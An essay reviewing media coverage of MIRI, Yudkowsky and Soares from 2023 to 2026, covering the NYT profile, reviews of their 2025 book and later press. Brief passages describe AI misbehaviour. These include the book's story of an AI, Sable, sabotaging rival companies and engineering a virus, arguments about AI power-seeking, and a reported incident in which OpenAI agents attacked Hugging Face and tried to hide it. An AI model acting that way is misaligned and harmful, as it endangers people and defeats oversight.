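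This was a reversal for Yudkowsky too. In the comments on his "Death With Dignity" post, he had told people who put their hopes in policy to try banning gain-of-function research first, which can make viruses more dangerous. He thought that was a much easier problem. When a reader brought this up on LessWrong after the TIME essay, he answered that he had been arguing against people who thought policy would solve everything, and that he was still no great optimist about it, but "there is just nothing else left."

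Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote to Bourgon's post. She thought research was MIRI's real advantage beyond the short term, and that technical arguments aimed at regulators, government science advisers and the labs would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public. Another critic worried that if alignment research seemed to succeed in the next few years, even misleadingly, MIRI would lose the credibility to warn about anything else. One reply was that MIRI should say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong.

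### A refusal to sound reasonable

In May 2024 MIRI published its communications strategy, written by Gretta Duleba. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and stay within the Overton window, the range of policies that people will take seriously. She declined, and wrote that MIRI wanted to shatter the window.

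Duleba argued that politicians normally compromise, and that a compromise would not prevent extinction. She thought they would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. Other organisations were already making the moderate case, and she wrote that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also thought audiences were tired of political performance and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. She accepted that MIRI might lose invitations in the short term.

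The TIME essay was the best available test of this approach, and the result was mixed. It attracted an enormous readership, and within a day Doocy was asking about MIRI's argument at the White House. It also gave critics a passage about an airstrike to attack. Yudkowsky later defended his plain wording partly on the grounds that people invent things when a writer leaves the details vague, but some critics had invented a nuclear threat even though he gave the details. A softer essay would have avoided that, but Doocy might not have asked about it.

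MIRI's main audience was policymakers, their staff and their advisers, especially those with experience in national security. MIRI did not expect to persuade most AI experts and did not think it had to, but it still wanted to argue with technical people because only they could hold it to a high standard. It planned a new website, a short book for general readers and a longer online reference. Duleba called this lasting material "rock" content. Interviews and social media were "wave" content, meant to bring people to the rock content.

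She also said MIRI would not organise protests, build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, or try to make Yudkowsky more famous. It already depended too much on his "time, energy, and endurance", and hoped to find another spokesperson.

In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Mitchell Howe writes that the first year went slowly. At the start of 2024 the team consisted of Duleba and Rob Bensinger, who had done most of this work alone since 2014. By the end of April it had hired Harlan Stewart as a generalist, and Joe Rogero and Howe as writers. Late in the year Duleba stepped back from managing the team to work with Yudkowsky, and Duncan Sabien took over some of her duties.

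The new website missed its planned launch in 2024, partly because of difficulties with web developers and changes of plan, but mainly because of the text. The writers had to explain technical and upsetting ideas precisely to people who knew little about AI, and they made many false starts. Senior staff and the new writers also disagreed about their readers. Senior staff knew the many ways clever people misunderstand MIRI's arguments, while the new writers had taught difficult subjects to ordinary audiences, and each side doubted that the other's approach would work. By the spring, Duleba had concluded that this disagreement was a major reason so little got finished.

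Journalists had wanted more interviews in 2023 than MIRI could give, but demand "slackened somewhat" in 2024. Howe lists three media appearances as highlights: a panel in June, the PBS News Hour in August and a conversation with the scientist Stephen Wolfram in November. Yudkowsky represented MIRI each time, so the institute had not yet found a second spokesperson. Howe gives no audience figures, and Duleba had admitted that the effects were hard to measure.

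Some of the team were disappointed by how little they had published. For 2025 they planned to err on the side of speaking promptly, even when they were not fully satisfied with the wording. Howe also mentioned at least one large project that was still secret, probably the short book in Duleba's plan, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025.

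## The New York Times profile of September 2025

On 12 September 2025, four days before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale, the New York Times published a profile of Yudkowsky by its technology columnist Kevin Roose. The headline was "A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down". Yudkowsky at first refused to be profiled because he thinks rational people should care about ideas rather than personalities, much as he had told Wired News in 2001. He eventually agreed, partly because he hoped the article would win people over to the cause.

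Roose begins with his first meeting with Yudkowsky, who put the chance that AI would kill Roose at 99.5 per cent. In 2023 TIME had given Yudkowsky's estimate for the whole of humanity as 99 per cent. The higher figure halves the chance of survival, but nobody has a method that could tell the two apart. Yudkowsky seems to agree. Near the end of the profile he complains that people now exchange probabilities of everyone dying as they used to exchange predicted dates for superhuman AI, and tells them to stop making the numbers up. Roose does not point out that the profile opens with a probability from Yudkowsky himself.

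By a rough count, a little under half of the profile is about Yudkowsky's childhood, fan fiction, influence and appearance. About as much is about the argument, if Roose's own doubts count as part of it, which is a far larger share than Wired News or Harper's gave it. Roose gives MIRI only a few sentences. He writes that Yudkowsky founded it, that it is a Berkeley nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, that Soares is its president and that some young rationalists went to work there. He doesn't mention that somebody else runs it or describe its staff's daily work.

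The profile reports that before the book tour Yudkowsky trimmed his long beard and replaced a golden top hat with a newsboy cap, which he put down to "observer feedback". MIRI had refused to soften its message, but his appearance did change for the campaign. MIRI had also planned not to make Yudkowsky more famous, which a profile in the Times was bound to do.

### "For two decades"

Early in the profile, Roose writes that for two decades Yudkowsky has been telling anyone who will listen that building powerful AI is a terrible idea. But Yudkowsky moved to the Bay Area two decades earlier, in 2005, and Roose later explains that he went there to pursue "friendly A.I." Timelines records that building such an AI was then still the purpose listed on the institute's tax forms.

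Yudkowsky's warnings by then were about AI that other people might build carelessly. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he explains that he never had much hope of approaching an AI project thirty years later with results that would make its machine safe. The builders would need to have worked with far greater concern "from the ground up", though not necessarily "in MIRI's basement". He wanted a sufficiently careful project to go ahead, and MIRI might be that project.

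Wei Dai, who had been arguing with the institute about this since 2004, returned to the dispute after the book came out. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (Dai, 2025) described MIRI's plan of around 2013 as building a "world-altering" Friendly AI and called it a bad plan even if alignment had turned out to be easy. Dai argued that a small team working fast and in secret could not get enough outside scrutiny. Dai compared this with cryptography, where the whole research community can look for flaws, yet methods with published proofs of security have failed years later because a proof rested on a wrong assumption. Dai thought that if Yudkowsky's ideas had *almost* worked, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

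Dai could not recall MIRI saying in those years that nobody should build such a machine, and MIRI's history dates its campaign for a halt to 2023. So Roose correctly says that Yudkowsky has been warning people for twenty years, but misstates what he was telling them to do during most of that time.

The mistake is easy to make. Dai remarked that MIRI's old ambition had been common knowledge on LessWrong twelve years earlier, but that proving it now took evidence that was hard to find. Even one commenter who had worked in the field for years had thought a Friendly AI with that much power was mainly a test case for thought experiments.

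Other journalists wrote similar summaries that autumn, of varying accuracy. Arc quotes Yudkowsky declaring in 1998 that his first allegiance was to the singularity and that "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." It then says he changed his mind and devoted himself to sounding the alarm, which again leaves out the years when he meant to build a safe machine. The New Statesman (2025) is more accurate and describes three stages: early delight at the prospect of superhuman intelligence, then a belief that a dangerous AI could be aligned with human values, and finally an expectation of doom.

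The middle stage matters to anyone deciding how far to trust Yudkowsky, because it means he has reversed himself twice on what to do about superintelligence. Dai credited him with being able to change his mind, which few people do, but thought he took years to do it and that his new position was often seriously wrong too. A Times reader who knew of the reversals might conclude instead that a man who has admitted two large errors is unusually honest. Roose's phrase "two decades" gives readers no reason to consider either view.

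Roose also repeats TIME's mistake about April 2022, though more cautiously. He notes that some people took the "Death With Dignity" announcement for a joke, but still reports it as a change of strategy, from aligning AI to helping people accept their fate.

### Roose's objections

In their last conversation, Roose put a series of objections to Yudkowsky. He first asked whether researchers had made enough progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, to give people better ways of controlling powerful systems. Yudkowsky answered that nothing in the past 25 years had invalidated the underlying theories, and compared the question to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed his mind about rocks falling off cliffs.

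This is Yudkowsky's weakest answer, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence the way people have observed falling rocks. Roose had also asked about a tool, which can help even if the theory of the danger is completely right. MIRI's reply is that researchers still understand these systems far less well than they would need to in order to align a superintelligence. Either Yudkowsky did not give that reply or Roose did not print it.

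Roose asked Yudkowsky whether he should pay at least as much attention to harms AI was already causing, such as lost jobs and delusions among chatbot users. Yudkowsky accepted that some of these were real, but said the suggestion was like telling Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, to spend his time on the Radium Girls, factory workers of the 1920s who got radiation poisoning from painting watch dials. The comparison works if the larger danger is real, which is the point in dispute.

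His answer about the benefits of AI is stronger. He agreed that it could make a great tutor and help to discover drugs, but said this was not worth exterminating all life on Earth. Somebody who thinks the risk is far lower than he does could still accept that argument. Roose puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5 and 10 per cent, and few people would take a medicine with a one-in-twenty chance of killing everybody. Roose is, as he says, a tame moderate by comparison, but he describes his figure as a rough feeling, and "catastrophe" can mean much less than extinction, so the two men may be estimating the chances of different events.

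Roose also asked Yudkowsky whether he worried that followers might turn to violence or other extreme acts. He replied that humanity was more likely to die of doing too little than too much, and that it would be foolish to avoid the subject because somebody might twist his words. This defends talking about extinction but does not say whether he worries, or why a follower should not attack anyone. He gives a much better argument against such attacks in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

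Roose's most serious disagreement, at the end of the profile, was political. He saw essentially no chance of an international treaty to stop AI, since the Trump administration wanted to speed AI up and hundreds of millions of people were using it without any obvious sign of doom. He still gave Yudkowsky and Soares some credit for saying plainly what they thought. Roose raised all these objections himself and did not bring in an AI researcher to press them, so Yudkowsky never had to answer a follow-up from someone who knew the technical work.

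### Dull, fair, and the word "prophet"

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly roundup of AI news and broadly shares MIRI's fears, was satisfied with the profile. In *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, he called it a basic recitation of facts that would tell his regular readers little, but considered "fair, mostly accurate and in good faith" a great result for a profile in the New York Times. The economist Robin Hanson, who had debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky at length in 2008, was disappointed, and Mowshowitz agreed that it could have been more interesting. The profile was hardly meant for people who had followed Yudkowsky for seventeen years, and it may be about right for somebody who has never heard of him.

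The headline was repeated more widely than the arguments. By December, Lawfare, a site on law and national security, was reporting that the Times had named Yudkowsky "AI's prophet of doom". MIRI particularly wanted to reach Lawfare's readers, and the site introduced him to them with that label.

The most damaging comment came from the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who said that MIRI had mainly sped up what it opposes. Roose supplies evidence for this, although he uses it to show Yudkowsky's importance. He reports that Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, their first major investor, and that Sam Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI" and suggested he might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize.

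### Altman's compliment

In Altman's full remarks, posted in February 2023, the peace prize would be for speeding up AI, though in the profile it looks like praise for Yudkowsky's warnings. Altman began by saying that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", where AGI means AI that can do whatever a human mind can. Transformer's *Book Review* quotes that line and calls it "twisting the knife". Altman thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, so in his view Yudkowsky had helped the world by accident.

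In *The end is nigh*, a review for the Spectator, Ball (2025) uses Altman's "critical" remark as Roose does, as a reason to take Yudkowsky seriously. The remark is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced people, because Altman was in a position to know why he and his colleagues started OpenAI. But Altman was much worse placed to rank Yudkowsky above everyone else in the history of the field, and he had a motive to tease a man who wanted his company shut down.

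Transformer adds that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was an avid reader of Yudkowsky when young, and that Dario Amodei, a founder of Anthropic, was an early follower of the movements Yudkowsky helped to create. These links are looser. Many people who read Yudkowsky did not start AI companies, and an ambitious programmer could have had other reasons to start one.

### The introduction to Thiel

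The DeepMind story is the best-documented part of the charge. Sebastian Mallaby tells it in *The Infinity Machine*, his 2026 book about the company. According to millicosm's summary of the book in *Book Review*, Shane Legg took Demis Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The Independent profiled Hassabis around the time of that Summit, in 2010.

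Business Insider, drawing on earlier reporting in the Times, describes Hassabis arriving at a party at Thiel's house with a plan to talk about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders the next day. Hassabis said he had been preparing for that meeting for a year. If so, he would probably have found another way to reach Thiel without the party.

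Other facts suggest that the introduction mattered. DeepMind had no product in mind, and a prominent AI researcher had told Hassabis that his idea was "just nonsense", according to Blockworks. In December 2010 Thiel's firm paid $2.3 million for nearly half the company. Hassabis would hardly have accepted that price if other investors had been eager to invest. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Mallaby's book, reports that Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian. Few investors can have thought that way, and Thiel was the institute's main backer.

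According to the same post, by late 2012 Thiel was refusing to invest more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012. But if Thiel was even roughly right, Hassabis might have had to wait only a year or two for a friendlier market without the introduction. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Dai cites an article saying that Legg first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky did not yet believe AGI was dangerous. If the talk set Legg on the path to DeepMind, it was therefore because of Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm, not his later warnings. Dai searched online for why Yudkowsky made the introduction ten years later, when he did believe in the danger, but found no explanation.

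### Would it have happened anyway?

The same commenter, who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, distinguished MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI from its efforts to tell the world how important superintelligence would be. MIRI's critics tend to conflate the two. He doubted that the plan had sped anybody up, since Hassabis probably expected it to fail and was following a very different technical approach. He thought there was a strong case, at first glance, that telling the world about superintelligence had brought dangerous AI closer, but he also credited it with helping to build the field of alignment. He had mixed feelings about the result, but leaned towards telling people when their lives are at risk.

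Dai thought the plan had also done harm by making it very hard for people who wanted AI paused or stopped to get attention and resources. A commenter found this plausible but asked for examples.

Much of the progress in AI did not depend on the institute. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that convinced the industry to invest in neural networks came from a university group in Toronto. Google had started a neural network project, Google Brain, before it bought DeepMind. The companies might have formed later or under other people, but somebody would very likely have built large models once chips were cheap enough.

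Yudkowsky has blamed Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, for destroying a spirit of cooperation among the few people then working towards advanced AI. That may be true, but it is a weak defence if Yudkowsky's own writing was "critical" in starting OpenAI. MIRI's 2024 history openly describes the plan of MIRI's founders to speed up AI, but does not mention the introduction to Thiel. It does say that from 2013 MIRI tried to help the alignment field outside MIRI get off to a good start.

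The evidence supports a smaller claim than Yglesias's. The institute helped DeepMind get started when few investors would have, and it drew into AI some of the people who later led DeepMind's rivals. Showing that this was its main effect would require estimating how much later the same systems would have arrived without the institute, and weighing that against what the alignment researchers it inspired have achieved. Yudkowsky thinks those researchers have achieved very little, which makes it hard for him to dispute Yglesias's claim.

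## The 2025 book campaign, its reviewers and the coverage of 2026

MIRI had never run a major book launch, and it spent about eighteen months preparing for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mostly out of public view. It announced the book in May 2025, four months before publication. People who preordered could watch Soares talk online in August with Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, and could ask both authors questions in September. MIRI also ran a competition for supporters to design the advertisements.

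MIRI's *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* explained that early orders mattered because bestseller lists add them to the first week's sales. The September post asked readers to consider buying a few copies as Christmas gifts, and to write Amazon reviews without worrying about a "Perfectly Polished PR Strategy". MIRI's own strategy was fairly polished, with a publicist and a media kit for journalists on the book's website.

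### From a three-star general to Steve Bannon

In 2024 MIRI had aimed its strategy at policymakers, especially those with national security experience, and the book's early endorsements fitted that plan. The endorsers included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center; Suzanne Spaulding, who had run the US government's main cybersecurity agency; and Jon Wolfsthal, who had advised President Obama on nuclear security.

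Endorsements of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* varied in strength. The book's website quotes the actor Stephen Fry, who wanted to stand over every political and corporate leader until they had read it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, was more careful, calling the book a "thought-provoking scenario" that helps to bring out important questions. Vitalik Buterin recommended it for understanding "the basic case" for thinking superintelligence uniquely risky. Bengio and Buterin thought the book worth reading, but neither wrote that its argument was right.

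MIRI also counted Matthew Yglesias among the book's supporters, although he thought MIRI had mainly sped up what it opposes.

Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on programmes whose audiences rarely overlap. Soares went on *War Room*, the podcast of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Will Cain interviewed him on Fox News. Yudkowsky talked to Kevin Roose on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. One or both of them also appeared on the BBC, ABC, Ezra Klein's podcast and Sam Harris's. Bannon and the actor Whoopi Goldberg both recommended the book. This range helped MIRI, because a treaty to stop AI would need support from more than one party. It also made MIRI harder to label politically, as Harper's had done in 2015 with "apocalyptic libertarians".

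The book's website lists fourteen outlets, including CNN, NPR and Wired, under the heading "Mentioned in". The heading is accurate, but not every mention was favorable. The Atlantic, which is on the list, published both an excerpt from the book and an attack on it.

### Seventh on the list

MIRI (2026) told its newsletter readers that the New Yorker, the Guardian and Audible had named the book one of the best of 2025. The book also reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. A bestseller list ranks books against each other in a particular week but does not show how many copies each sold. Supporters who ordered early, or bought several copies because MIRI had asked them to, would also have raised the book's position. Seventh place is therefore stronger evidence of a well-organised launch than of a readership beyond MIRI's supporters.

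The audience for the interviews was probably much larger. MIRI (2025) put it in the "millions" in an appeal for donations that December, without breaking the figure down. It also wrote that "the end goal is not media coverage" but a world in which people understand the danger and respond adequately. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book by that standard but saw promising signs. Its staff found that strangers and friends knew more about the issue, and members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy at a hearing.

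Most of this evidence comes from conversations with MIRI's own staff, and people tend to be polite to authors. MIRI seems to have recognised this problem, because it wanted to hire somebody to measure which arguments worked. The book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned.

MIRI described journalists' reactions as "often polarized", with some calling the book a must-read and others dismissing it. But reviewers were often judging different things, such as the argument, the authors, or the political effect of making that argument in public.

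### Crossing the street without conquering the city

Konstantinou, who teaches English, made the most detailed criticism of the argument in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review for Arc. He concentrated on the claim that an AI with almost any goal would seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro had made a similar case at the 2007 Singularity Summit. Konstantinou objected that wanting to cross the street does not compel him to conquer the city, even if conquering it would make the crossing slightly more convenient. He thought the authors had treated an AI that seeks some power as one that seeks as much as possible.

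The objection is strong for goals that take little effort to finish. Someone who wants to cross the street is done once they have crossed it, and a war would take more effort than it saved. The objection is weaker for a goal with no natural end, such as making as much of something as possible, and weaker still if conquest would take the machine very little effort. So the dispute depends on whether training would give an AI at least one open-ended goal.

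Yudkowsky and Soares cannot say which goals training would produce, and they treat this as part of the danger. They compare AI training with evolution, which shaped people to eat and reproduce, yet people went on to invent artificial sweeteners and birth control. They expect an AI's real wants to be just as "weird and surprising". Konstantinou replied that these human tastes make sense once you know their history, and that you cannot infer what a trained machine will probably want from the huge number of things a mind could want. He is right about the second point. But he also accepted that perhaps nobody would have predicted the human tastes in advance, and engineers who get only one try would need to predict what their AI will want.

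Kraus (2025) put the main objection in the title of the Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. By calling the questions "unsettled", Kraus allowed that the authors may be correct but denied that they know it.

People at Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, went further and called the case for doom unfalsifiable. They complained that the critics who said their work would destroy the world had no standard argument for them to answer. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, in a copy posted on LessWrong, says the book came closer than anything else to supplying one. That was a kind of success for MIRI, which had wanted to give opponents a lasting text to argue with.

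The charge of unfalsifiability has some basis in the book. Its middle chapters tell a story about an AI called Sable that sabotages rival companies and engineers a virus. The book presents only the story's ending, human extinction, as a prediction, and nobody would be alive to confirm it.

Soares answered in a 2026 podcast, which Gioino (2026) reported for Fortune in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. He said that somebody watching him play chess against Magnus Carlsen could be sure who would win without knowing which piece would deliver checkmate, and he compared his own confidence to that. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands the details, because a forecaster can be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. But people trust Carlsen to win because they have seen him play, and nobody has observed a superintelligence.

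The book lists dangers that people ignored, from leaded petrol to Chernobyl. The Guardian's reviewer answered with a list of failed predictions of disaster, in a passage that Currier (2025) reposted in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. That list runs from Malthus on population to the Y2K bug, and includes Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". His claim is the strongest example, because the same fear had made him hurry to build an AI in 2000. Y2K is a poor example, since programmers spent years repairing the fault, and the institute had used it in 2001 to argue for starting early. Neither list shows how often such warnings come true. The reviewer also wrote that a person can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right", which is the fairest remark in any of these reviews.

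In November 2026, more than a year after publication, Jeremy Williams called the book's title hyperbolic in a review on his blog. The authors had tried to prevent this reading by writing in the book, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

### "He is not, however, a serious person"

In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the New Statesman, Watkins (2025) judged Yudkowsky far more than the book. He wrote that Yudkowsky dealt with the most serious subjects there are, death and extinction, but was not a serious person, and that treating him as one harmed everybody. His main argument was psychological. He wrote that stories about the end of the world give shape to lives that otherwise just stop, and that Yudkowsky had always really been writing "about and against death" rather than about AI.

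Watkins's evidence includes the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote for his brother Yehuda, who died at nineteen in 2004. Watkins found it moving and revealing. It probably shows how Yudkowsky thinks about death, but it cannot explain the origin of his fear of AI, because Yudkowsky says he had concluded two years before Yehuda died that his own designs could have killed everyone. Yudkowsky had already told John Horgan that psychoanalysis was no way to forecast facts. Watkins more or less conceded the point in his last paragraph, writing that he could not say whether AI would one day kill us all.

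He also made two mistakes that affect his case. He placed LessWrong before the founding of the institute, which is nine years too early. And he wrote that the authors had made Yudkowsky presentable by leaving out his talk of nuclear strikes on data centres. Yudkowsky had never proposed nuclear strikes, and the book keeps what he did propose. It calls for a ban on owning more than eight of the best GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring, and for governments to destroy unregistered data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. Konstantinou quotes the authors' reason, that "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons".

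Konstantinou, following the philosopher Émile Torres, made a better version of the complaint about presentation. Konstantinou pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares think a safe superintelligence would be desirable one day, perhaps after people have re-engineered themselves to be cleverer, and that they play this down in the book. MIRI does not hide this hope, and its chief executive wrote in 2024 that never developing superintelligence would be a tragedy. But someone who had read only the book could easily join the campaign without learning that its leaders eventually want the technology.

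### "Useful idiots"

The Atlantic published a long edited excerpt from the book's second chapter, and later a rebuttal by the science writer Adam Becker. Becker called the authors "useful idiots", as Konstantinou reports. He thought they shared the fantasies of the technology executives they opposed, since both groups had faith in a godlike machine and disagreed only about whether it would be kind. Becker said worrying about extinction might offer "enjoyable escapism", but it distracted people from smaller and more certain harms. The AI researcher Gary Marcus similarly wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that the authors were probably strengthening AI companies by "accidentally hyping their wares".

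The history of DeepMind and OpenAI partly supports Marcus, because people who took Yudkowsky seriously went on to found or fund AI companies. But asking governments to ban a product is a risky way to advertise it, and companies that only wanted publicity could find safer allies. Becker's point about distraction is about priorities, and it only works for readers who already think the danger is small. Yudkowsky's answer to Roose about the Radium Girls assumes the danger is large.

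Konstantinou read both critics and still thought that dismissing the authors would be a mistake. He himself feared that alignment would succeed and that very powerful systems would then faithfully serve a handful of executives, investors and generals. He also raised a political objection that holds even for a reader who accepts the rest of the book. The authors model their treaty on nuclear arms control, which works because enriched uranium is hard to make and large facilities are easy to see. AI needs enormous data centres now, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts. If a superintelligence could eventually run on something small, counting chips would no longer be enough, and governments that believed the book might feel obliged to watch everyone all the time.

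Yudkowsky had partly foreseen this objection in his TIME essay, where he called for governments to lower the cap on computing power as training methods improved. That answers the objection for some years, but leaves open what happens when the cap falls to the level of an ordinary computer.

NPR let its listeners judge the dispute for themselves. Kaste (2025), in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, photographed Soares and reported on the tensions in Silicon Valley. The reading list put the short version of the authors' argument, published in the Atlantic, directly above Becker's rebuttal, and linked to research suggesting that AI was not yet speeding up the development of smarter AI. The word "doomers" in the headline slants the piece a little, but a reader who followed those links would have learned more about the dispute than from most of the reviews.

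### Soares does the talking

In 2024 MIRI wanted to depend less on Yudkowsky and find another spokesperson. Watkins thought Soares's contribution to the book had been to rein in Yudkowsky's wordiness, but in 2026 Soares did much of the public speaking. In February he spoke at the University of Texas at Austin, hosted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson (2026) announced a short talk, followed by what he was sure would be an "extremely lively" discussion.

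In March Soares was due to speak at a march in San Francisco organised by Stop the AI Race, a group separate from MIRI. The marchers wanted the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to promise to pause work on the most advanced AI if every other major lab did the same. MIRI had decided in 2024 not to organise protests.

By the end of June a clip from his talk at Harvard had spread widely on TikTok. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) also reported a survey of the Harvard audience's views before and after the talk, an attempt at the measurement MIRI had lacked. He gave long interviews to the left-wing site Novara Media and to *Americano*, a podcast from the conservative Spectator, and appeared at a CNBC meeting of chief executives with Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. Bourgon also went on Fox News, where he connected Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, to MIRI's wider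 worries. He was due to debate the policy writer Dean Ball at Yale on whether to ban superintelligence, but Ball's travel was delayed and the event became a conversation.

Yudkowsky remained MIRI's public face in film. Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows the director as he looks into the risks of AI while preparing for a new baby. His interviewees include Yudkowsky. The film played at Sundance and SXSW and opened in late March. As with the book, MIRI concentrated on the first few days and, according to *MIRI newsletter 125*, urged supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend so that cinemas would show the film for longer. It later put a banner on its website saying the film was streaming.

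A 2026 podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy shows how isolated Soares could still look. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalled the open letters and draft laws of a few years before. Its introduction said that people had since moved on to using AI for work and for planning their children's birthday parties, then added, "But Nate Soares didn't move on."

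### The retirement account

In October 2026 Soares appeared on *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, a podcast hosted by Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of the Atlantic. He said that he did not save for retirement and had paid nothing into his old 401(k) from Google for ten years. When Thompson asked whether humanity was more likely than not to be gone within the next ten years, Soares said yes, that was "how it looks to me".

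Business Insider, Fortune and many smaller outlets reported the remark within days. TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) both used the present tense, as though he had just decided to stop, but he had stopped in about 2016. Fortune's headline got this right, and Tech Times UK corrected the impression in the line below its headline.

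Other outlets made Soares sound more certain than he had. Futurism's Wilkins (2026) wrote in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* that he was "so sure we're all going to die", although he had told Thompson that he did not think it inevitable. Wilkins's wording has some support, because Konstantinou puts Soares's odds of doom above 95 per cent, with no ten-year limit. There is less support for Pujol (2026), whose *Je n’épargne pas pour ma retraite*, on the French site Journal du Geek, promised to explain why this AI specialist "no longer believes in the future". In Russia, ИноСМИ's *Подсчитано* (2026) translated the report from Business Insider's German edition under a headline that means "Calculated: the risk of humanity's destruction by AI exceeds 50%". Soares had not calculated this but had given his impression when a host asked for it.

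*Former Google Engineer Says He Stopped Saving For Retirement* (Tiarsmith, 2026), published on a personal finance page, suggested that readers try living on $2,095 a month, the average retired person's Social Security cheque. Its illustration was a picture from a *Terminator* film. The article also warned that people who don't save give up their employer's matching contributions. This is sensible advice for most people, but it probably didn't apply to Soares, because TIME had reported in 2023 that MIRI did not match its staff's contributions.

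TIME had told much the same story three years earlier, about the institute rather than Soares. The story about Soares is better than most about somebody's private life, because his choice follows from his argument and suggests that he means what he says, though it doesn't help readers decide whether he is right. Tech Times UK and Journal du Geek pointed out that Elon Musk had also told people in January not to worry about retirement savings, because he expected AI to make everyone rich.

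Fortune's Gioino gave the argument the most space. She summarised the book's case and reported Soares's view that nuclear weapons are less dangerous than AI because they cannot escape and make themselves more explosive. She also reported that he wished to buy up the world's supply of AI chips.

Near the end of her article, Soares says he can imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if those centres had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. He compares this to American strikes on Iran's uranium enrichment sites. Less than a year earlier, a committee of the Canadian parliament had invited Bourgon to give evidence. The 2026 headlines were about a pension rather than Soares's remark. A similar remark by Yudkowsky had made headlines in 2023, although he referred only to "rogue" data centres and did not name an ally.

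### After the laboratory heads asked to slow down

In July about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and many tried to hide what they had done. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Soares told Thompson that Coxon had contacted him a day or two earlier. Soares had advised him to consider organising his colleagues instead of quitting, but was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him. Gioino wrote that Soares's own warnings had reached a wider audience since then.

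Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had not said what anyone should do about the danger. MIRI, by contrast, had published a draft treaty with its book. Lawmakers were also moving towards MIRI's position. Two days before Forlini's article, Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported for TIME on bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligence. Three years earlier, TIME had published Yudkowsky's call to shut everything down.

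Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that the heads of other laboratories, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require outside testing, let governments block risky training runs, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.

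This is still far from MIRI's demand. Amodei opposes a general pause, while MIRI wants governments to stop the work everywhere until somebody knows how to do it safely, which could take decades. A journalist could still accurately call MIRI extreme, in the sense that it asks for much more than almost anyone else with influence.

Headlines in October called Soares an "expert", a "leader" and a "top AI safety researcher". The last label came from Futurism, which in 2023 had described Yudkowsky as wanting to shut AI down "by any means necessary". Editors may have chosen these labels partly because an alarming story needs an authority, and "expert says" attracts more readers than "campaigner says". Soares's years at Google helped too. He left in 2014, but 24/7 Wall St. and Fortune still introduced him as a former Google engineer, whereas articles since 2001 had mentioned Yudkowsky's lack of schooling.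 "Researcher" is a generous description of somebody who now spends much of his time campaigning, but it makes readers more likely to hear him out.

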